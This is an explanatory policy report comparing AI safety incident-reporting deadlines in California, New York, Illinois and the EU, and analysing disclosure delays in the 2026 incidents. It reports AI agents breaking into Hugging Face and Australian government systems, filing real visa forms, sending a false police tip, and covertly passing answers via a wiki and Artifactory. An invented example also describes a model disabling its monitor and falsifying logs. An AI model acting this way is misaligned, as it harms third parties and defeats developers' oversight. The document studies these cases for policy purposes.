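# Disclosure lags and strategic timing in AI safety reporting

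## What a reporting deadline is, and which ones AI developers face

A reporting deadline is the time by which the law requires an organisation to report an event to an authority. Drug makers, medical device manufacturers and listed companies have faced such deadlines for decades, but the companies that train the largest AI models have faced them only recently. METR, which evaluates AI models, summarised the rules in July 2026. The European Union's rules have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

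Reportable events include a developer losing control of a model, the theft of a model, and a death to which a model contributed. An authority that learns of such an event early can warn others and help contain the damage. The developer usually needs some time to find out what happened, but it may also prefer to report later because of a product launch or a funding round. Strategic delay means waiting because it benefits the company, rather than to establish the facts. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish strategic delay from time spent investigating. How much room a rule leaves for strategic delay depends on the length of the deadline, which event starts the clock, who receives the report, and the penalty for reporting late.

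### From the event to public knowledge

In an invented example, a model running inside a developer's own systems disables part of the software that monitors it on 1 March and writes false entries into the log. An engineer notices the gap on 8 March. The engineer's manager passes the matter to the safety team on 10 March, and on 20 March the company's lawyers conclude that the law requires the company to report it. The company files the report on 23 March. An official reads it a week later, and in June the company publishes an account on its website.

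This case has seven steps: the event, its detection, escalation inside the company, classification as reportable, filing, reading by the authority, and publication. The *detection lag*, from the event to when the developer notices it, is seven days. The *reporting lag*, from noticing the event to telling an authority or an affected party, is 15 days. The *publication lag*, from noticing the event to telling the public, is about three months.

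A legal deadline covers only the middle part of a disclosure lag. It has a *trigger*, which starts the clock, and a *reporting window*, the time allowed between the trigger and the filing. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a developer to report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". If the company discovered the incident on 8 March, when the engineer saw the gap, it filed on the last permitted day, 23 March. If it discovered the incident only on 20 March, when it understood that the event met the legal definition, it could have waited until 4 April. The two readings put the deadline 12 days apart, which is also the difference between a 15-day window and a 72-hour one.

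None of the rules sets a deadline for noticing an incident. SB 53 affects detection only indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks, which must cover how they identify critical safety incidents. A company that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report, so each company in effect sets its own duty to look for incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the EU's rulebook for developers of the most capable models, goes further. Companies that sign it commit to looking for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to telling users and other businesses how to report one. The code also calls for companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because by the time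 a company becomes aware of an incident the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

Only whistleblower reports have a timetable for escalation inside the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to run an anonymous channel for staff who work on these risks, and to report their concerns to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, which is about six times as long as the reporting window. An employee with good grounds for alarm may go straight to the state's Attorney General, and any member of the public may report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Illinois has similar whistleblower protections. Justine Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's law has none.

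The American laws set no deadline for the authority to act after it receives a report. California's Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send it, but by no particular date. The exception is *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems in uses such as hiring and credit. It gives the national authority seven days from receiving a notice to take appropriate measures.

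### The rules side by side

The three American laws share most of their text. Each requires a "frontier developer" to report, meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, though smaller ones must still report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, took these thresholds from California's law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

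The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't set a number of days. Those numbers are in Measure 9.3 of the code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show that it complies by some other adequate means. A signatory's fine would be for breaking the Act, not the code itself. The Next Web put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

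Article 73 imposes a separate duty, which binds a frontier developer only if it is also the provider of a high-risk system. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

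| Rule | Trigger | Window | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency | As above | As above |
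| New York RAISE Act | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases, as in California | An office within the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases, as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
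| EU code, Measure 9.3 | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in the incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the Act | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Becoming aware of the serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | None in the article itself | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

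The deadlines differ as much in their triggers as in the length of their windows. California's window starts on "discovering" an incident, a term the statute does not define. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a Route Fifty news report on the New York bill, describes the California rule as applying only once an incident has definitively taken place. On that reading, the company in the invented case had until 4 April.

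Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts to run when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". The test is objective, so knowing those facts is enough, even if nobody at the company has formed that belief. If the engineer's finding of 8 March was sufficient, the report was due on 11 March and the filing of 23 March was 12 days late. The company's best defence would be that the decisive fact emerged only on 20 March.

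The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's deadlines, adds a second test to the Illinois one. A company must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred *or* within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The section does not specify which period controls when both apply. The earlier deadline is the natural reading, since otherwise a company could postpone its deadline by postponing its determination, and the reasonable-belief clause would have very little effect. But a lawyer defending a late filing would certainly argue for the later deadline.

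Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware "of the involvement of their model in the incident". If a power operator learns on Monday that its control system has failed, but the developer learns only on Thursday that its model was involved, the two days start on Thursday. The developer can't wait for proof, because an incident is reportable once it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood".

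Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The 15 days can also start when the deployer, the business that uses the system, becomes aware of it. A provider that establishes the link on day 4 but files on day 14 meets the 15-day limit but violates the requirement to report immediately. The American laws have no such requirement, so a California developer can lawfully file on day 15 with facts it had on day 2.

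The 72-hour window in New York's RAISE Act also appeared in SB 1047, California's earlier frontier bill. *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, a note by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, called that window "aggressive". California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and its successor gave developers 15 days. Route Fifty reported that New York Governor Kathy Hochul at first proposed to copy the 15 days, but legislative leaders had the 72 hours and the reasonable-belief trigger restored. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, however, the final amendment cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation now costs a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. For any company large enough to face the fine, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

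### What counts as reportable

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a *critical safety incident*, almost to the letter. The New York version is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). An event qualifies if it is any one of these:

- Someone gains access to, alters or removes the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Whoever has them has the model.)
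- Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

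A risk counts as a *catastrophic risk* if it is material and foreseeable, and if a frontier model could play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

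This definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Stealing a model's weights does not count if nobody is hurt. A model breaking into another company's servers probably does not count either, unless somebody is injured, the damage is enormous or the model also deceived its own developer. The wording on catastrophic risk leaves unclear whether the harm itself must reach 50 casualties or $1 billion, or whether smaller harm from the same sort of conduct would count. The first reading fits the definition better. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second, slightly wider definition, which includes property damage resulting from stolen weights. It helps determine which employees the law protects but does not affect what developers must report.

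Deception of the developer is the only item on the list that requires no injury or damage, and it takes the most judgement to identify. Somebody has to decide whether the model's conduct amounted to deception, whether the test in progress was of a kind that tends to prompt it, and whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased. Two careful people could disagree about this for weeks, so in a case like the invented one, most of the reporting lag is likely to come from classifying the incident. The choice of trigger determines whether that time counts against the developer.

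Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Samwald and colleagues applied these categories to the models underlying AI systems and added serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't list. This added category covers cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, whether an intruder takes the weights or the model copies itself out.

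The two definitions cover different incidents. If model weights are stolen and nobody is injured, the company has five days to report it in Europe and no duty to report it in the American states. If a model helps to bring about a single death without any loss of control, the company has ten days in Europe and probably no duty in the states. The invented case, in which a model switched off its own monitoring and harmed nobody, may well be reportable in California, but in Europe it looks like a *near miss*, which the code's glossary defines as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The code sets no separate deadline for near misses. Data on them belongs in the report of a real incident, if the company can reasonably connect the two.

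### Two clauses that loosen the EU code

The time limits in Measure 9.3 apply "save in exceptional circumstances". The code's glossary defines words as ordinary as "appropriate" and "including", but not this phrase. Measure 9.3 contains no test for what is exceptional, no designated decision-maker and no limit on the extra time. One recital narrows the phrase somewhat, because signatories accept in it that the whole chapter should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A developer that had lost the use of its computers in an attack would have a good claim to more time, while one whose lawyers were still arguing about the definition would have a poor claim, especially since the first report may be incomplete. That report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, and the company's response and recommendations, each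 to the best of the company's knowledge, and notes what is still missing. The root-cause analysis can come in the later reports that the code also requires. Neither the American laws nor Article 73 contains an exception of this kind.

The other clause lets a signatory report similar serious incidents together. If several occur "within the reporting timelines", the signatory may include them all in the report on the earliest one, as long as that report is on time. If a developer learns of one breach on a Monday and a similar one that Thursday, a single report, due on Saturday, may cover both. The authority then hears of the later breach sooner than it otherwise would. But the number of reports may no longer equal the number of incidents, which will matter to anyone who tries to measure developers' behaviour by counting reports.

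It is less clear whether the clause can also postpone a report. An unresolved incident calls for an update at least every four weeks. If the "reporting timelines" include those updates, a developer might be able to hold its report of a similar breach in week three until the next update, instead of sending it to the AI Office within five days. The text permits that reading but doesn't require it, and it doesn't define "similar" as applied to incidents.

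### A report to an authority is not publication

Every deadline in the table is for a confidential report to a government office. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists and rivals cannot obtain them through records requests. In Europe, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover what companies send to the AI Office. The code provides for publishing summaries of some safety documents, but not of incident reports.

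The California Legislature explained in the statute that making such reports public could put people in danger or "compromise the response to an incident". A description of how a model got around its safeguards could serve as instructions for the next attempt. In both California and New York, the stated purpose of the deadline is to inform public authorities promptly of ongoing and emerging risks. California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

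Beyond that, the laws require an annual summary, which is anonymised and aggregated. California must produce one from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028, while the first from Illinois is due by 1 January 2029. If a developer reports an incident to Illinois within 72 hours in January 2027, it might therefore not appear in an official summary until almost two years later, without the company's name. The summaries go to legislators and the governor, and the statutes do not separately require their publication.

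A developer remains free to speak earlier. The American laws prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, but they don't regulate when it speaks. The reporting lag and the publication lag can therefore vary independently. A company might file a report within hours and say nothing publicly for a year, or publish a blog post about an event that no statute required it to report. Outsiders can generally observe only the publication lag.

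### Federal law in the United States

Federal law has no counterpart to these state rules. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer of 16 September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found no federal statute specifically for developers of highly capable AI and no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear obligation to tell the public.

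Older laws also cover some AI incidents because of their consequences. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. Unlike reports under any of the AI laws, this disclosure is public as soon as the company makes it. The rule does not apply to developers whose shares are not publicly traded. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed, and federal statutes add duties for sectors such as health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deception if it conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards, but this power comes with no reporting deadline.

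Merken and Scarcella also described bills before Congress. One would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if no harm has occurred, which would go well beyond the state definition. The three state laws already provide for a federal system. Each lets the state designate a federal reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal rule then satisfies the state rule by following the federal one. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time as it goes to the federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

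## How long developers took to disclose the AI incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without permission. (An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using a web browser or other software.) Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that none of these break-ins has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in the American state laws. The developers therefore had no clear deadline and largely decided for themselves when to disclose the incidents.

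The best documented of these incidents, by far, took place at an Australian government website. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on those papers. Dates for the other incidents come from the companies, journalists or outside researchers, and some are approximate.

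### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's national health insurance. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and went into non-public files behind Medicare's statistics portal, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own statements. The government said it did not believe the model had reached any personal information.

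| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency | 88 |
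| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI, and OpenAI briefs officials | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts of this case put the delay at 84 days and others at about a month. The 84 days run from the agent's access until OpenAI sent its email, and include nearly eight weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed anything. The month runs from OpenAI's discovery in mid-August to the same email. Fischer and Presta use the month when they write that OpenAI "waited a month to tell the government". Albanese, who said the company had taken "way too long", counted from the access.

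The figure of 84 days is also one day too high, because it runs from the US date when the agent got in (18 June) to the Australian date when the email arrived (10 September). The gap is 83 days in either time zone, from 19 June to 10 September in Australia or from 18 June to 9 September in California.

A widely carried Associated Press story, which ABC News published as *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), makes a larger error by dating the access to 18 July. The official transcript, Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), gives June, as do OpenAI and the tabled papers. The July date would make it seem that OpenAI had discovered the intrusion within a month. The public announcement also has two dates because of the time difference. Albanese spoke in New York on the evening of 23 September, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent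 hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) appeared at 7.14 a.m. on 24 September in Australia.

These dates give a detection lag of 54 days, a reporting lag of 29 days and a publication lag of 43 days. According to the papers, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the company may have noticed it slightly earlier. In that case, the detection lag would be slightly shorter and the other two slightly longer.

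### What OpenAI did with its 29 days

After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing old training and evaluation runs, which is how it found the access. The company said it had meant to give the affected agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete (Tilo, *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches*, 2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted a fuller picture of what had happened before it contacted anyone affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

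The investigation covered billions of runs, but Services Australia did not need its full results to act. OpenAI knew by 12 August that one of its agents had got into the Medicare portal, and a short warning that week would have let the agency close the hole about four weeks sooner.

The extra time did not produce a settled account either. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the company's public post of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing of 22 September. If OpenAI had sent a brief notice in August and a correction in September, the government would have been no worse informed at any point.

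OpenAI has conceded most of this. It first responded that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information (quoted on 24 September in Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Four days later, it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), writing that it "should have handled our response better". Kwon flew to Sydney to repeat the apology in person. He promised that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, keep them updated, and extend its review back to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

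OpenAI's choice of recipient added to the delay. It wrote to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They missed the email on 10 September and found it nearly 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI could have used better channels. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the incident, though Altman may not yet have known of it. Kwon told the inquiry that in future the company would make sure to notify several parts of government.

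The government was responsible for most of the delay in the last 14 days, from the email to the public announcement. Services Australia took five days to confirm the problem and alert the signals agency, and another four passed before the prime minister's office heard. After that, according to the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might go public before ministers were ready. OpenAI did not, so it shares responsibility with the government for that part of the publication lag.

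### The other Australian agencies

OpenAI's review found access to three more agencies' systems. The company told the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the same day it told Services Australia. It told the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September, but did not tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement.

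OpenAI gave a different reason in the institute's case. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had judged the activity to be below its threshold for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI also said that its agents had tried to get around the institute's access controls and failed, which a hospital regulator would probably call a near miss. OpenAI did not say in its post what the threshold was, so outsiders cannot check whether the company applied it consistently.

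Australia's government set up a taskforce and began examining whether the Medicare intrusion broke the law. It is also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

### Hugging Face

During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, in a blog post on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

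Smalley and Greig describe this as OpenAI waiting five days to confirm the hack. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI says it ran a conventional security response and disclosed the break-in publicly "the next day". The two accounts are compatible only if OpenAI counts from about 20 July, perhaps because it traced the attack to its own models then. If so, it took one day to disclose the break-in, and the rest of the delay was detection. If it knew by 16 July, it waited five days after Hugging Face's account to identify itself as the source.

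A full explanation took longer. On 23 July, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report after its review but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 25 July, Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI did publish its technical report, and it let METR carry out an outside investigation, which METR published on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's first statement.

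OpenAI also reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, though it is unclear whether it had to. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The word "insufficient" suggests that the office objected more to the report's contents than to its timing. The investigation seems to have been preliminary, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission was still planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

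### The German wiki

The agents in this case wrote about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, and used it to pass answers to one another during tests. Their first successful post was on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and on 22 June the posting stopped.

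OpenAI did not announce any of this. A group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

If the visitors of 21 June were OpenAI employees who understood what they were looking at, the detection lag was 28 days, and the public heard about the incident 75 days later from someone outside the company. This is plausible because the posting stopped within a day, but the network addresses cannot establish who was browsing or what they concluded. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had learned of the episode weeks before the researchers' report and had kept it hidden while handling the Hugging Face affair, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson replied that the company's lawyers had not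 discouraged an investigation, which does not address the claim that leadership hid the episode.

OpenAI said it had categorised the wiki episode differently from the Hugging Face incident. It had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend, "largely as a research question", and reported it in research publications. The Hugging Face incident was a security incident and went through the security team's procedures. The wiki episode looked to OpenAI like another example of behaviour it had already documented in its research.

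This argument has some merit. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and The Next Web noted that this kind of episode doesn't fit cleanly into any category in the EU code. But the wiki's moderator had spent part of June cleaning up after someone else's experiment, and OpenAI could easily have told the moderator whose agents they were. The research category also had no deadline, so once OpenAI had classified the episode as research, nothing would have forced the company to revisit it. In September, OpenAI said it was still notifying other parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways. It promised rules for disclosing misalignment and issued them later that month.

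### Gemini's intrusions

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They report no explanation from Google.

This single, brief account deserves less weight than the Australian record. It covers only the publication lag, and Google or the laboratory may have told the three companies much earlier. That would change how the delay should be judged, because the companies could have repaired their systems before the public knew. Even so, the two months are hard to attribute to slow detection, because Google had an answer ready when a reporter called.

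### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it did not name. On 9 October it published more cases, two of which have usable dates. Hoefer (2026) describes both in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

In one case, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. The public learned of the episode about two months after the latest applications and five months after the earliest. Anthropic had probably not noticed or understood the May applications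 by August, since the model filed more then.

In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip. It then told the police within about two weeks, possibly within a few days, and disclosed the incident publicly soon afterwards.

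Anthropic replied in its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Three days before that report came out, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, had appeared at the same Australian inquiry as Kwon. Orr said that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, and that it would have told the government of any "within a matter of days or sooner". The police case is roughly consistent with this as a claim about reporting. But the police department had by then gone about two months without a warning, which shows that a company can keep a promise to report within days and still leave the affected party uninformed for months.

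The White House's newly formed Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately. A few days later it put an official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. "Immediately" presumably means immediately after detection, in which case the demand would have made little difference to the Philadelphia case.

### Slow detection and decisions to wait

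A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between a developer noticing an incident and reporting it. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have required OpenAI to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the access. A 15-day deadline would have brought the email forward by 14 days. If OpenAI had instead noticed the access on the day it happened and then waited the same 29 days, Services Australia would have heard 54 days earlier. In this one case, faster detection would have saved about twice as much time as the 72-hour deadline.

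Slow detection accounts for most of the delay in the Philadelphia and Medicare cases, and probably in the visa case. A company still bears some responsibility for slow detection, since it decides how closely to watch its own agents. OpenAI reviewed its June runs only after the Hugging Face break-in, and it says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review. Some of the 54 days therefore reflect an earlier choice not to build such monitoring.

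By its own account, OpenAI chose to wait during the 29 days before it sent the Medicare email. It is much harder to tell whether the delay was also strategic. OpenAI was conducting a genuine investigation while also dealing with the aftermath of Hugging Face and then with the wiki story. It emailed Services Australia five days after that story broke. The publicity may have hurried the company, or the timing may be a coincidence.

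In the wiki and Gemini cases, the company seems to have decided not to publish, rather than to publish later. In both, it spoke only after outsiders had the story, and there is no sign that it had planned a date for disclosure. When a company never intended to report an incident, the measured lag is how long researchers or journalists took to find out, rather than how long the company delayed its report.

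### Why these cases cannot show typical behaviour

By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving misaligned agents. The public knows the dates of only a handful of those notices. OpenAI may have told most of the others within days or taken longer than it did in Australia.

These few incidents are not a random sample, either. Albanese announced the Medicare breach partly because he was angry about the delay, and there might have been no press conference if the right official had received a prompt phone call. This kind of selection makes developers look slower than they are. But the sample also omits incidents that developers never noticed, or noticed but never mentioned, which makes developers look faster. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

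For the most recent months, a list of incidents drawn up in early December 2026 would include only those disclosed quickly. If an agent broke into a system on 1 October and the news took as long to come out as it did in the Medicare case, the public would not hear until 6 January 2027. The list would miss that incident but include any October incident that the developer disclosed within a week. A comparison of the summer with the autumn would therefore show faster disclosure even if nothing had changed.

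Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. A developer that searches this hard will find old cases, each with a long detection lag, so its record will look worse than that of a developer that does not search. The four Australian cases came from a single review, and much the same people presumably decided when to report them, so they count for little more than one observation.

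In the table, the detection lag for the wiki assumes that OpenAI noticed on 21 June. The lags for the three smaller Australian cases start in mid-August.

| Incident | Detection lag | Reporting lag | Publication lag | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 54 days | 29 days | 43 days | Wanted to establish the facts first; has apologised |
| Victorian Department of Health (OpenAI) | About 7 to 11 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 6 weeks | As for Medicare |
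| New South Wales crime statistics bureau (OpenAI) | About 7 to 11 weeks | About 5 weeks | About 6 weeks | As for Medicare |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (OpenAI) | About 7 to 11 weeks | About 6 weeks | About 6 weeks | Below its threshold for disclosure |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Unclear | Unclear | 1 day by OpenAI's count; 5 days after Hugging Face's post | Followed its usual security procedure |
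| German wiki (OpenAI) | 28 days | Unclear | 75 days, through outside researchers | Treated it as research, not security |
| Three companies (Google) | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly 2 months, after a journalist's question | None reported |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; 2 to 5 months after the events | Called the impact of its cases minimal |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | About 2 months | 2 weeks at most | About 2 weeks | As for the visa forms |

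## Report within hours, or investigate first: the two opposed views

OpenAI waited 29 days before writing to Services Australia because it wanted to understand the breach first. Many legislators and officials think a company in that position should have to report within hours or days, even if it hasn't finished investigating. They include Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois legislators who passed SB 315, and the officials who lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Australian ministers lean toward this view, although Prime Minister Albanese didn't specify a time limit when he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

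The best-documented argument for investigating first comes from OpenAI, in its evidence to the Australian inquiry and its published procedures. The argument is that a report has to be right to be useful, and that getting it right takes time. OpenAI no longer defends the 29 days, but the argument does not depend on how the company behaved in that instance.

### The case for reporting within hours

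A victim can act on very little information. In the Medicare case, a two-line message in August would have been enough. Late notice can also mean that evidence is lost, because many organisations keep detailed server logs for only a few months and have no reason to save them if they don't know of an intrusion. The developer has a record of what its agent did, but only the victim can check that record against the server logs.

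Time matters more when the incident is one of a series. OpenAI's agents exchanged answers on the German wiki, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that other OpenAI models did much the same inside the company, using a software repository called Artifactory to exchange messages between supposedly separate training samples. It also reports that models uploaded files to public hosting sites at least three times, once despite instructions to use only local files. A developer can search for repeats only in its own logs. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all got into outsiders' systems in 2026, and only someone who hears from all three companies can tell whether the agents did it in the same way.

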